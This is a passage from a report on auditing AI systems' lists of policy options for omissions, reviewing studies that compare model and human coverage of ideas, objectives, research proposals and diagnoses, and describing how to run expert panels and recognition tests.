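|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out people | 88.9 | 89.4 | 88.5 |
| Best single model | 62.2 | 66.6 | 55.3 |
| Average model, high temperature | 49.5 | 55.2 | 53.4 |
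| Average model, low temperature | 20.8 | 22.0 | 39.9 |
| Average model, both temperatures | 35.2 | 38.6 | 46.7 |
| Mixture of all the models, same number of responses | 56.1 | 67.6 | 54.4 |

The models mostly stayed near common responses and left the rest uncovered. Their answers were rarely strange, since between 94 and 98 per cent lay close to something a person had written, compared with 90 to 93 per cent for the held-out people. Larger size didn't improve coverage within this range. At the high temperature, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model covered slightly less than the 7-billion one on all three tasks. This is weak evidence about the leading commercial models, which Yang and colleagues did not test.

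Embeddings often match responses that express different ideas. Those errors affect both the AI models' scores and the held-out people's score, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either score alone. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three embedding models, and each time people covered more than any of the AI models did.

The shortfall was greatest for unusual responses. Yang and colleagues ranked the reference responses from typical to unusual, mainly by their distance from their neighbours and from the centre of the sample. On the rope task, the best model covered 70 per cent as much of the whole reference sample as the held-out people did, but only 41 per cent as much of the most unusual 30 per cent. The figure fell from 75 to 24 per cent for word lists and from 62 to 41 per cent for fan fiction. People also covered unusual responses less well than typical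 ones, so the models' extra shortfall would have been hard to see without the held-out sample.

Pooling the models had limited benefit, much as mixing four companies' models had added only a little variety to product ideas. With the total number of responses held fixed, a mixture of all ten model and temperature combinations beat the best single combination only on word lists, by one percentage point. Keeping every response, ten times as many as the held-out people gave, raised coverage to roughly 70 to 80 per cent, below the people's 89 per cent. Each added model covered fewer new responses than the one before.

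Comparing sample sizes is more encouraging for an auditor with a small budget, because small human samples covered about as much as model samples ten times larger, or more. A sample of 200 rope uses from people covered 63 per cent of the reference sample, about the same as 2,000 from the best model. Fifty human word lists covered slightly more than 500 from the best model, and 200 pieces of human fan fiction covered clearly more than 2,000 from the best model. However, the 200 human rope uses still missed over a third of the reference sample.

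This design also favors people because the reference sample contains only human responses. A model gets no credit for a good use of a rope that nobody in the sample mentioned. People's lead over models may be smaller in an audit whose reference set also includes options from other sources.

For fan fiction, Yang and colleagues also looked at what the missed passages had in common. The best model missed 915 of the 2,000 reference passages in one split. About 89 per cent of the covered passages named a character from the books, compared with 60 per cent of the missed ones, and the missed passages were twice as likely to include characters from outside Harry Potter. Part of this difference may come from the set-up, since the model wrote complete stories on request and the human texts were excerpts from a fan site. The same step would be useful in an audit, because a city would learn more from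 a finding such as "most of the missing measures put a legal duty on somebody" than from a coverage score.

### Human answers in places models rarely reach

A model's failure to list an idea matters only if the idea was worth having. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the human responses least like a model's are also worse. (Kibum Moon, a psychologist at Georgetown University, is not the Moon who co-wrote the RAND paper on agenda control.) The researchers scored each response with a two-part measure called EDGE (Expansion of Divergent Generative Expression).

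The first is outlyingness, or how far a response lies from any dense cluster of other responses. Uses for a brick tend to cluster around building things and weighing things down, so grinding a brick up to make dye is an outlier. The second is ambiguity, or how poorly a response fits into any one cluster. A clustering program gives each response a degree of membership in every cluster, with the degrees adding up to 1, and

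ambiguity = 1 − the highest degree of membership.

A garden wall might have a membership of 0.9 in the building cluster and an ambiguity of 0.1. Stacking bricks for a giant game of Jenga might have a membership of 0.4 in building and less in every other cluster, for an ambiguity of 0.6. Moon and colleagues calculate both parts with three embedding models, put the six results on a common scale and average them. They score a longer text by averaging the scores of its sentences, and a list of uses by averaging the scores of the uses.

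Moon and colleagues applied EDGE to three tasks. The first used admissions essays by students at three American universities or colleges, all from 2022 or earlier. In the second, 241 people listed unusual uses for a brick or a knife, nearly all of them for both. In the third, 1,018 undergraduates advised Becky, who works at a pizzeria and has found that her friend and flatmate is stealing food from it. If she reports him, he may lose his job and be unable to pay his share of the rent. GPT-5-mini did the same tasks. When the researchers pooled equal numbers of human and model responses, the human responses scored about 1.0 to 1.3 standard deviations higher on EDGE in all three tasks.

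To find responses in the model's blind spots, they scored each human response against 120 model responses. They left out the other human responses because an idea that many people shared would otherwise have looked ordinary even if the model never produced it. They compared these scores with nine outcomes. A slope of 0.2 in the table means that a response one standard deviation further into the blind spots scored 0.2 standard deviations higher on that outcome.

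| Task | Outcome | Slope | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | Creativity, automatic score | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.35 |
| Essays | Author's SAT score (admissions test) | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Essays | Author's college grades | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Brick and knife | Originality, human raters | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| Brick and knife | Originality, automatic score | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.10 |
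| Becky's problem | Originality, human raters | 0.20 | 0.13 to 0.26 |
| Becky's problem | Originality, automatic score | 0.17 | 0.11 to 0.23 |
| Becky's problem | Quality, human raters | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.08 |
| Becky's problem | Effectiveness, automatic score | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.11 |

Moon and colleagues decided in advance that a slope of −0.10 or lower would count as a meaningful disadvantage. All nine intervals lie above that threshold, and five lie entirely above zero. The researchers conclude that the responses in the blind spots were no worse than the others and sometimes better.

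Some of the nine outcomes don't measure whether an idea is good. SAT scores and grades describe the author, and the link with them is weak. Unusual answers get higher originality ratings almost by definition, so a positive slope there is not surprising. The last two rows come closest to measuring whether an option would work, which is what a city would want to know. On those, the unusual answers did about as well as the rest.

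The essays also came only from students who had enrolled. If admissions officers had rejected applicants whose essays were unusual and bad, the remaining unusual essays would look better than unusual essays in general. The other two tasks don't have this problem.

Moon and colleagues repeated the brick analysis with one list from each of 66 models from 12 providers. The gap in EDGE between people and models was still about 1.5 standard deviations. People whose uses lay further into the blind spots of all 66 models received higher originality scores, with slopes of 0.17 from human raters and 0.16 from the automatic scorer. Length probably doesn't explain the difference between people and models, because the gap appeared both when GPT-5-mini used nearly three times as many words as people for the same number of brick uses and when the 66 models were terser than people.

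When the object was a fork, 193 people working alone scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher than 100 people who used GPT-4, and those furthest from the assisted group's answers were again no less original. The two groups were recruited separately and had slightly different time limits, so GPT-4 may not account for the whole difference. But the result suggests that a panel using a chatbot is a weaker source of options to compare with an AI system's list than a panel without one.

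Another result suggests that creativity scores are a poor way to identify a model's more unusual options. Among human responses, those with higher EDGE scores also received much higher creativity scores. Among the model's responses, the link was close to zero for essays and Becky's problem and slightly negative for the brick and knife. A model can therefore get a high creativity score for an answer that belongs to one of its usual clusters.

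### Research ideas

Listing uses for a brick takes little specialist knowledge. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) made a similar comparison for experts. They took 11,683 published papers, about half from machine learning conferences and half from the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model extracted the central idea and identified several earlier papers that had probably inspired it. Nine models were then given the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and each proposed one new idea.

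One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted every idea, including its own, by the kind of gap it addressed and the kind of method it used, with seven categories for each. Synthesis, which means combining or reconciling existing approaches, was the method in 5.1 per cent of the human ideas and in 22.5 to 38.7 per cent of the models' ideas, depending on the model. The observation that two lines of research were disconnected was the starting point for 12.1 per cent of the human ideas and 47.1 to 64.2 per cent of the models' ideas.

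The size of the gap depended on the field. In machine learning, synthesis made up 6.6 per cent of human ideas and 35.5 to 59.9 per cent of model ideas. In *Nature Communications*, the figures were 3.4 per cent and 8.8 to 19.5 per cent. An auditor shouldn't assume that a system's habit is equally strong in every subject.

Giving a model six papers and asking for an idea may encourage it to combine them. When Chen and colleagues tried a more neutral wording on two models, the share of synthesis fell from 38.7 to 33.7 per cent for Qwen3-8B and stayed at 22.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The new wording still asked for an idea based on the papers, though, so they tested the effect of the phrasing more than that of the task. Giving the models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts increased synthesis slightly. Letting them reason at length before answering increased it a lot, to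 52.2 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 30.7 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The same two models' ideas were more similar to each other than to the human ideas. The average similarity was 0.83 between the two models' ideas, 0.78 between DeepSeek's and the human ones, and 0.72 between Qwen's and the human ones. This supports using people as well as a second model, even for technical subjects.

The human ideas had an advantage because they had all survived peer review. Researchers may propose many combinations of existing methods that they later abandon or that reviewers reject, and the sample excludes these. Synthesis could therefore make up well over 5.1 per cent of researchers' first ideas. The labels are also less certain than they seem. Two of the researchers agreed closely with the labelling model, but they only judged whether its labels were acceptable, which is easier than choosing labels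 independently.

### What a skewed distribution does to a short menu

A system that favours one kind of option can still produce the others. In a short menu, however, the rarer kinds may hardly ever appear. If each of eight options has an independent probability p of being of a certain kind, then

chance that the menu contains that kind = 1 − (1 − p)⁸.

Chen and colleagues found that 9.13 per cent of the human ideas involved replacing a component of an existing method, compared with 0.92 per cent of ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At those rates, 54 per cent of lists of eight human ideas would include a replacement, compared with 7 per cent of lists of eight model ideas. The models' lists would contain two or three syntheses on average, while the human lists would usually contain none. The models can still suggest replacements, and a list of 100 of their ideas would have a 60 per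 cent chance of including one.

Real menus are not random draws, and this can make omissions worse. Suppose there are ten kinds of heat measure, and a system produces eight of them 11.5 per cent of the time each and the other two 4 per cent of the time each. Regulating landlords is one of those two. A menu of eight random draws would include a rule for landlords 28 per cent of the time. If the system instead lists one option from each of the eight kinds it produces most often, the menu never includes one, even though the difference in frequency is only moderate. A menu of ten options chosen the same way would include a rule for landlords.

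A human sample can help to show that such an absence is not due to chance. If 3 per cent of people's answers mention the landlord rule, a source with the same tendency would leave it out of 200 independent answers only about 0.2 per cent of the time (0.97²⁰⁰). If none of the system's 200 answers mentions the rule, the auditor can say that the system suggests it less often than people do, which is more useful than saying that the system rarely suggests it. The 3 per cent is an estimate, and with a small human sample the true figure could easily be 1 or 6 per cent.

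### Whether the missed ideas are any good

Moon and colleagues' conclusion conflicts with Terwiesch and colleagues' finding that potential customers were less willing to buy students' products that were further from any AI idea. That study compared 200 product ideas from students in 2021 with 200 from GPT-4, and college-age Americans rated how likely they were to buy each product. The average likelihood was 40 per cent for the students' ideas, 46 per cent for GPT-4's ideas without examples and 49 per cent for its ideas with them. Only 5 of the 40 best ideas came from students.

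Terwiesch and colleagues then measured the distance from each student idea to the nearest GPT-4 idea and fitted a line:

predicted purchase intent = 0.556 − 0.288 × distance.

Predicted purchase intent is 44 per cent for an idea at a distance of 0.4 and 35 per cent for one at 0.7. In Moon and colleagues' units, the slope is about −0.28, with an interval from about −0.42 to −0.15. The whole interval is below −0.10, the limit they had set for a meaningful disadvantage, so the two studies do disagree.

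The studies probably differ partly because they measure value differently. Average purchase intent is high for products that meet a common need and low for products that only a few students would love. GPT-4 tends to propose things that many students could use, so ideas further from its own may have smaller markets. Moon and colleagues found positive slopes for creativity, originality and the author's academic record, none of which depends on how many people want something. Their slopes for quality and effectiveness are near zero. The conflict is therefore only between "somewhat worse" and "about the same".

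The studies also used different sets of model ideas. Half of GPT-4's ideas came from a prompt that included six highly rated student ideas from earlier classes. A student idea close to that half may resemble those earlier ideas, so ideas near GPT-4's could look good for a reason that has little to do with what GPT-4 omits. This version of GPT-4 also dates from March 2023, and its ideas were much less varied than those of most later models that Terwiesch and colleagues tested. Moon and colleagues used GPT-5-mini and then 66 models, so the ideas left over in their study are ones that a more recent model, or a large group of models, rarely produces.

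The two measures of distance also differ. Terwiesch and colleagues use the distance to the nearest idea. EDGE also gives a high score to a response that falls between clusters, even when some model response is fairly close to it. EDGE then averages over a person's whole list, which could hide one excellent use among several poor ones.

A less likely explanation is that students described their odder ideas badly. When GPT-4 rewrote all the student ideas in its own style, average purchase intent rose by less than one percentage point, which could be due to chance.

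An auditor cares less about the average than about whether some of the distant ideas are good, and some probably are, even in the product study. Distance explained only 8 per cent of the variation in purchase intent. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, a correlation that weak would still leave about 41 per cent of the more distant half of the ideas above the median in purchase intent. Terwiesch and colleagues also found that students and GPT-4 each produced 48 ideas that were above the median in both purchase intent and novelty. GPT-4's lead came from ideas that were appealing but not novel, of which it had 74 and the students had 30.

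Becky's problem is the closest of these tasks to public policy, because it asks for a practical solution that affects several people with different interests. But it is only one problem, and the answers came from undergraduates. Together with the product study, its results suggest that an option's distance from the model's list is weak evidence about its merit, and may count slightly against it. An auditor should screen distant options like any others and expect to reject many of them. A study that asked blinded specialists to rate the likely effect of policy options at different distances from a model's list would be much more informative.

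### What human samples cannot show

People omit options too. The held-out people in Yang and colleagues' study missed a tenth of the reference responses even with 500 or 2,000 attempts. People could miss a much larger share of the options on policy questions, which often require more knowledge than thinking of uses for a rope. Few people know, for example, whether a city can stop an electricity company from disconnecting a household. A model trained on housing law may list options that no member of the public would. Specialists know more than the public, but their lists may also have gaps.

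Recent human samples may also contain AI-generated answers. Terwiesch and colleagues cite audits of Prolific, a site for recruiting paid research participants, that put contamination at about 4 per cent and possibly below 1 per cent. But Schaeffer and colleagues suspected much heavier contamination in their pilot. The rate probably depends on the task, since it is easier to copy an idea from a chatbot than to have one complete a product survey.

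This contamination makes a model look more complete than it is. Suppose a model covers 40 per cent of what people think of on their own, but a fifth of the sample copied their answers from a similar model, and the first model covers all of those answers. Its measured coverage would be 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 52 per cent. The copied answers would also lack whatever the model tends to leave out. Moon and colleagues avoided this problem by using essays written before ChatGPT appeared. A city could do the same with old consultation responses, although these won't include measures that became possible or familiar later. It could also ask people to write their lists in a room without phones.

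The tasks limit how far these results apply to real decisions. A use for a brick needs no budget or legal authority and harms nobody, so almost any answer is acceptable. A missing style of fan fiction reduces variety, but nobody needed it to make a decision. The studies support the general claim that models produce less of the range of human answers than another group of people would, especially the unusual ones. They don't show what share of good heat measures a model omits, so an auditor has to measure that with people who know the subject and the city.

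## Expert panels as a source of rival options

A sample of the public may not know what the law allows or what other cities have tried, so an auditor may also want lists from experts. A single expert is rarely enough. In *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, Engelmann and Gettys (1983) asked 12 graduate students in experimental psychology how the University of Oklahoma's psychology department could keep attracting able and motivated graduate students. The students dealt with the subject every day, and the researchers told them that a department committee would use their ideas. Each student listed actions until they ran out of ideas, continued when asked, and then logged further ideas for a week.

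Together the students listed 392 actions. Two researchers independently looked for duplicates and merged actions only when both thought they were the same, which left 180. The average student had listed 26 of these, about 14 per cent. The shortest list had 11 and the longest 63, so even the most productive student missed almost two thirds of the 180.

Engelmann and Gettys arranged the 180 actions as a tree. Its "limbs" are broad categories, such as educating students and faculty. Its "branches" are major actions within a category, such as improving the curriculum, and its "twigs" are specific ideas, such as offering a writing seminar. All 12 students listed something on four of the five limbs, and nine also did so on the fifth, life outside academic work. The students differed more in how many branches they covered, from 8 for the weakest to 26 for the strongest.

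The researchers called the pooled tree the "optimal tree" and measured each student against it, much as an auditor measures a menu against a reference set. They also called it a lower bound, because more participants would have added more actions. A rough calculation gives an idea of how many. If every action is equally likely to occur to anyone, 12 lists with an average of 26 actions will contain about 180 different ones when there are about 240 in all:

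240 × (1 − (1 − 26/240)¹²) ≈ 179.

The average student's share would then be 11 per cent instead of 14. Some actions come to mind more easily than others, so the true total was probably higher still. But the pool was very finely divided, with "Advertise the department" and "Advertise the program more effectively" counted as two actions. Merging such pairs would raise every student's share.

The students also rated the actions they thought best. They rated "Give students more money" highest, but two of the 12 had not listed it. Graduate students would benefit from that action, so they are not neutral judges of it.

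Engelmann and Gettys cite an experiment by Pliske and colleagues (1982) in which substantial payments didn't increase the number or quality of the actions participants listed. An auditor may have to pay experts to take part, but shouldn't expect a higher fee to produce a more complete list.

People are also poor judges of how much they have missed. In a second experiment, the same graduate students and 12 undergraduates listed ways a Canadian student in Oklahoma could get by with too little money and no right to take a job. The undergraduates listed about 11 actions each, and afterward their median guess was that they had missed five reasonable ones. But one participant in an earlier experiment had listed 35 for the same problem.

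Gettys (1983), in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*, the final report of this research programme, suggested that decision theory might have tackled its problems in the wrong order. Decision theory mostly studied how people choose from options already specified, and the best choice from an incomplete set may be a poor one.

### What people recognise but do not list

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested whether people can list the objectives that matter to them in a decision, such as a good salary or a short commute. Participants first wrote down every objective they thought relevant. They then ticked the relevant objectives on a master list of about 30, and marked which of the ticked ones matched something they had written. The remaining ticks were objectives they recognised as relevant but had not listed. The same procedure can be adapted to options.

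| Decision and participants | Relevant objectives listed unaided | Relevant objectives only recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a business school (62 MBA students) | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing a business school (70 executive MBA students) | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship (28 MBA students) | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In all three studies, people left out more than half of the objectives they later called relevant. The third group was choosing internships at the time and had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through, but did no better than the others.

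The missing objectives mattered to the students. In the first study, 71 per cent of the students had failed to list at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest. In the second, where students ranked the objectives a week later, 79 per cent had done so, and 35 per cent had missed the objective they ranked first. The internship students rated their recognised objectives at 6.8 out of 9 on average, against 7.4 for the ones they had listed themselves.

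These figures may overstate how complete the participants' own lists were, because participants were generous in matching them to the master list. One participant counted "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" as a match for the chance to interact with senior managers.

Bond and colleagues also describe a real case that is closer to an audit. In 1995, Keeney helped the disc-drive maker Seagate set objectives for a new software company it was building from about a dozen firms it had bought. He interviewed 12 executives separately for about an hour each, asked about groups they might have neglected, such as customers and shareholders, and let them revise their lists afterwards. The pooled list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36 per cent, and only one had named more than half. The executives agreed, on seeing the pooled list,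 that it described what the company wanted to achieve.

### The recognition test

An auditor can use the same method to test a menu. The auditor pools the menu with the rival sets, removes duplicates, rewrites every option in the same style and shuffles them. The people who have to make the decision then mark each option that they would want to consider, without knowing where it came from. The score is

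recognised omission rate = accepted options that the menu lacks / all accepted options.

Suppose the council committee responsible for the heat plan reviews the 20 reference options. It accepts six of the seven that were in the AI system's menu and eight of the 13 that were missing. The AI system therefore left out eight of the 14 options the committee wanted to consider, or 57 per cent.

How far this can replace an answer key depends on what the list contains. People are the best authority on their own objectives, so if a student says salary matters to her, there is little more to check. But whether an option would work is a question of fact. If a committee accepts the landlord rule, the omission matters because the committee wants to discuss the rule, but the rule may still fail to save lives or survive a legal challenge. The committee may also reject a good option because it is unfamiliar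 or would annoy landlords.

In medicine, researchers can check whether people recognize the correct answer. For *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), clinicians listed possible diagnoses for difficult cases, then revised their lists with help from a language model. In 73 cases, the final diagnosis was missing from the first list but present in the revised one. People can therefore recognize a correct answer they had failed to think of, although the clinicians had more training in judging diagnoses than most councillors have in judging heat measures.

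The main risk is suggestion, because an option on an official-looking list seems relevant just by being there, and ticking a box takes no effort. To reduce this risk, Bond and colleagues included a week's delay in their second study, which made it harder for people to remember which objectives were their own. In the third study, they added a bogus objective, "allows me to mentor other employees", to each student's list of relevant objectives before the students rated them. Its average importance rating was only 2.9 out of 9, which suggests that the students were not simply approving whatever they saw. But this was one item, and its rating doesn't show how many students would have ticked it on the master list.

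An auditor can measure suggestion more directly by adding decoys, which are plausible options that specialists have already judged useless or impossible for the city. Suppose the committee accepts 2 of 10 decoys. Let r be the share of the 13 missing options that it would really want to consider, and assume that it accepts all of those and accepts the rest at the same rate as the decoys. Then

8/13 = r + 0.2 × (1 − r), so r ≈ 0.52.

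About seven of the 13 missing options would then be real omissions, instead of eight. The correction works only if the decoys are about as tempting as ordinary bad suggestions, because nobody will tick an absurd one. It also helps to ask members to list their own ideas before they see the pool. If a member had already written down an option that the menu lacked, seeing the pool can't have prompted the idea.

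### Lists of objectives from experts and AI

Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, compared lists of objectives from GPT-4o Mini with six sets that experienced decision analysts had published. For each decision, they asked the model for objectives once with a simple prompt and once with detailed guidance on what makes a good set. They rated the lists from 1 to 7 on completeness and eight other properties, and asked analysts who had published the sets to check the ratings.

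| Decision | Completeness (simple / detailed prompt) | Missing from the AI's lists |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuating large buildings | 1.5 / 1.5 | property operations, risks to responders, effects on friends and relatives |
| Planning for cybersecurity | 1.5 / 3 | most of the specific harms that an attack causes (simple prompt) |
| Designing automated driving systems | 2 / 2 | speed, comfort |
| Assessing junior soldiers | 2.5 / 3.5 | motivation, resilience, confidence, self-esteem, work ethic (simple prompt) |
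| Choosing early-stage drugs to develop | 5 / 5 | economic cost to society |
| Military energy use | 6 / 5.5 | little |

The AI also included objectives that the experts had not. It listed scalability for both military energy and cybersecurity, and a diverse portfolio of drugs for drug development. Many of its other additions were only means to an end. For example, response time in an automated car matters because it affects safety, which was already on the list. Simon and Siebert count this as a fault, since it leads people to weigh the same concern twice. Including means may be less of a problem in a list of options, because the reader is looking for means.

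The experts had an advantage because their own sets were the standard for completeness. GPT-4o Mini is also a small model that newer ones have long surpassed, although Simon and Siebert report that their main findings held for the other models they tried, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeney, whose evacuation objectives were among the six sets, thought that both AI lists for that problem were "better than most individuals could create". This is plausible given how few objectives the Seagate executives named, and it is another reason to compare a menu with a panel's pooled list rather than one expert's.

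The score for military energy was probably high because the model had learned from the same public documents that the experts took their objectives from. An expert panel is likely to add most where its knowledge has not been published.

### Policy recommendations from experts and AI

In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025) compared policy recommendations from researchers and AI models. They took ten papers on social security from a Chinese journal, removed the researchers' recommendations, and asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to write their own from the rest of each paper. Three experts then ranked the three sets of recommendations without knowing who had written which. DeepSeek-R1's ranked first for nine of the ten papers, and GPT-4o's ranked last for nine.

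The winning lists still had gaps. For a paper on social insurance for delivery riders, DeepSeek-R1 left out the human researchers' proposals to change the minimum contribution period for pensions and improve outpatient insurance. It also proposed higher pensions for people who contribute for ten years without a break and self-service insurance terminals at delivery depots, and the researchers had mentioned neither. For a paper on families who care for disabled elderly relatives, the researchers recommended paid care leave, while GPT-4o proposed financial support for the elderly people but not for their carers.

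The researchers' and the models' lists each included recommendations that the other lacked, even though the models had read the researchers' analysis, which probably made the lists more alike. But Ke and colleagues chose these two papers to illustrate their results and didn't count the omissions in all ten. Journal articles also have limited space, so the researchers may have left out recommendations they had thought of.

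In *What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025), experts ranked four given policies in each of a series of scenarios about homelessness. GPT-4.1 had written almost all of the scenarios and policies. Researchers and experts reviewed these for realism, but the experts proposed no policies of their own, so a policy that GPT-4.1 had overlooked was generally not among the choices. The study therefore measures differences in priorities and can't reveal excluded options.

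The experts tended to prioritize policies that gave people more control over their lives or stronger ties to others, such as skills training and peer support. GPT-4.1 more often chose policies that protected people from immediate physical danger. In a scenario about people living in their vehicles in South Bend, Indiana, the expert preferred grants to help them move into stable rooms, while GPT-4.1 preferred a monitored car park. Le Coz and colleagues did not test whether models have the same priorities when they draft lists of options. If they do, an auditor should check whether options that build skills or social ties are missing.

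The experts often disagreed with one another too. Two experts from South Bend made the same first choice in only 20 per cent of the local scenarios they both ranked. In scenarios with no named city, experts from three cities agreed 33 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. One expert's preferences are therefore a weak standard for judging a list of options.

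### Diagnosis as a test with known answers

A medical case can have a correct diagnosis, whereas nobody can be sure which heat measures a complete list would contain. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 written cases from an online platform for doctors. Five language models each gave five possible diagnoses per case. The physicians had already given theirs, independently of the models, and could list one or several.

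The ranges in the table are for the five models.

| | One physician | Five physicians pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the correct diagnosis | 49% | 22% |
| Listed it when a model had missed it | 30–38% | 55–65% |
| Missed it when a model had listed it, as a share of all their misses | 31–51% | 17–32% |

The models missed the correct diagnosis in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, and most did better than the average physician. But one physician supplied the answer in about a third of the cases a model missed, and five physicians did so in more than half.

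These results provide an estimate of φ, the correlation between two sources' omissions, for a physician and a model. The best model missed 34 per cent of the answers and the average physician 49 per cent. Both missed about 24 per cent, compared with 17 per cent if their omissions had been independent. The correlation is

φ = (0.24 − 0.34 × 0.49) / √(0.34 × 0.66 × 0.49 × 0.51) ≈ 0.3.

Some of this correlation arises because some cases are hard for everyone. Zöller and colleagues also found that the models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong, so φ is probably higher for two models.

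The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old, and the platform's editors may have favoured cases with teaching value. Matching was also unusually easy because Zöller and colleagues could use SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that gives all the names for a disease the same code. There is no such vocabulary for heat measures.

Newer models may leave less for physicians to add. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared eight physicians with five AI systems on 150 invented cases in Polish. The systems were four general models, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and Doctorina, a medical product made by the company that employs most of the researchers. The physicians' first diagnosis was correct 57 per cent of the time, compared with 67 to 82 per cent for the AI systems. All five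 systems were wrong in eight cases, and in seven of those every physician who saw the case was wrong too. If the physicians' errors had been independent of the systems', the physicians would probably have got at least four of the eight right.

That is a harder test than the earlier one, because it counts only first choices and only cases that all five systems got wrong. Eight cases are also very few, and when everyone disagrees with the official answer to an invented case, the official answer may be wrong. The 27 cases that Doctorina got wrong are a better guide to auditing a single system. In 19 of them, at least one of the four general models was right. In diagnosis, other strong models may now supply many of the answers that one system misses, and physicians may add little once an auditor has several such models.

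This result may not hold for public policy. In the simulated consultations, the physicians and the AI systems could all learn about a case by asking questions. A heat plan may depend on facts that an AI system can't find out, such as which housing blocks have windows that don't open.

### Running a panel

The panel members should write their lists separately, before any discussion and without seeing the menu. A member who has heard a colleague propose cooling centres will think about them too, and the auditor can no longer tell whether the two had the idea independently. Simon and Siebert also recommend that people list their own ideas before seeing an AI's, so that the AI's list doesn't anchor them. The auditor should ask members not to use chatbots. Members can discuss their ideas once the auditor has locked the individual lists, and the auditor should record any options that come out of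 the discussion as a separate set.

Engelmann and Gettys asked students who said they had finished to keep going, because earlier participants had been able to. Keeney's questions about neglected groups served a similar purpose. In a heat audit, the organiser could ask what the city might spend money on, require, forbid or stop doing. The AI system should get the same follow-up questions. Otherwise the panel's longer list may reflect only the extra prompting. Extra time seems to help less, since the week with a log book added only 28 of the 392 actions in the Oklahoma study.

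The organiser also has to tell members how exhaustive to be. In *Green Shielding* (2026), clinicians checked lists of plausible diagnoses for patients' questions. For 66 per cent of the questions, at least one of two clinicians thought a diagnosis was missing, partly because the clinicians disagreed about how long the lists should be. An instruction such as "include anything you would want the council to discuss for five minutes" would reduce this kind of disagreement.

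Skill at generating ideas may matter in a panel member as well as knowledge of the subject. Neither group in Engelmann and Gettys's study was expert on the problem of the Canadian student, but the graduate students listed 213 actions and the undergraduates 127. The graduate students also did almost twice as well on a test of thinking up uses for everyday objects. The researchers suspected that this ability, more than expertise, explained the graduate students' long lists in the first experiment, but they left the question open because no non-experts had attempted the problem about the department. In earlier studies, car mechanics and curriculum advisers asked for possible explanations in their own fields produced lists nearly as incomplete as those of non-experts.

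An auditor should therefore choose people who differ from each other, not just the most senior specialists. For the heat plan, the panel might include a public health doctor, a housing lawyer, an engineer from the electricity company, a night nurse, a roofer, and tenants from top-floor flats. The tenants serve as experts on living in those flats. They may not know what powers the city has, but the lawyer can work that out when the panel screens the options.

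If a model plays these people, its suggestions belong with the other AI lists in an audit. A simulated tenant can only draw on what the model has learned about tenants, so if the model overlooks the landlord rule, its tenant may well overlook it too. Simulated stakeholders may still be a good way to improve a draft. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model revised a strategy against violent crime in response to criticism from "virtual stakeholders". The resulting draft was more detailed and closer to the evidence than one from a simple request.

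### When experts share a blind spot

People with the same training tend to read the same journals and attend the same conferences, so specialists on a panel may all miss the same options. Public health officials might all think of warnings and cooling centres and never consider tenancy law. The Oklahoma panel probably had this problem. All 12 members were graduate students in psychology, and they listed four times as many actions about education as about life outside academic work. Nobody asked people who had turned down a place in the department, who might have known best what was wrong with it.

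Experts may also omit options on purpose. An official who watched the council reject a landlord rule three years ago may not bother to list it. The organiser can ask members to include options they consider politically impossible and to mark them as such. The screeners can then decide whether the obstacle still exists.

The objection is most serious when the AI system learned about the subject from the profession's publications, because it then probably shares the profession's blind spot. The gaps that the panel does find are still real.

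An auditor can look for blind spots by removing one group's lists at a time and noting which options disappear. If removing the tenants' lists eliminates the landlord rule, none of the specialists had thought of it, and the auditor has a reason to recruit more people from outside the professions. If removing the public health doctors' lists changes nothing, another doctor is unlikely to add much. This check can't reveal options the whole panel missed, so it is worth recruiting at least one member the specialists would not have thought to invite.

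## Studies of what deployed chatbots leave out

Researchers chose the rope uses and the diagnostic cases, but people also ask public chatbots about gun control, tariffs and climate policy. Several studies have checked which positions the chatbots' answers leave out. Most compare an answer with the views people hold rather than with a list of possible actions, though their methods are similar to those of an option audit.

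### How well answers represent the public's views

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 60 questions. They call the test OvertonBench, after the Overton window, the range of positions a society finds acceptable. Fifteen questions were political and came from Model Slant, an earlier study of political bias in AI models. The other 45 were about values and everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age.

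The participants were 1,208 English speakers in the United States, recruited through Prolific to match the population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each was given three questions, so about 60 people responded to each question. For each question, they wrote a short statement of their view and rated how well each model's answer represented it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). They also voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other people.

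Poole-Dayan and colleagues then grouped participants who had voted alike, using a method adapted from Polis, an online system for large public discussions. The program tries many ways of dividing people and keeps the one that separates the groups most clearly. Each group counts as one viewpoint, and an answer covers that viewpoint if the group rates it at least 4 on average. On average, participants approved of 85 per cent of the statements they voted on from their own group and 49 per cent of those from other groups, so the groups differed but overlapped a lot.

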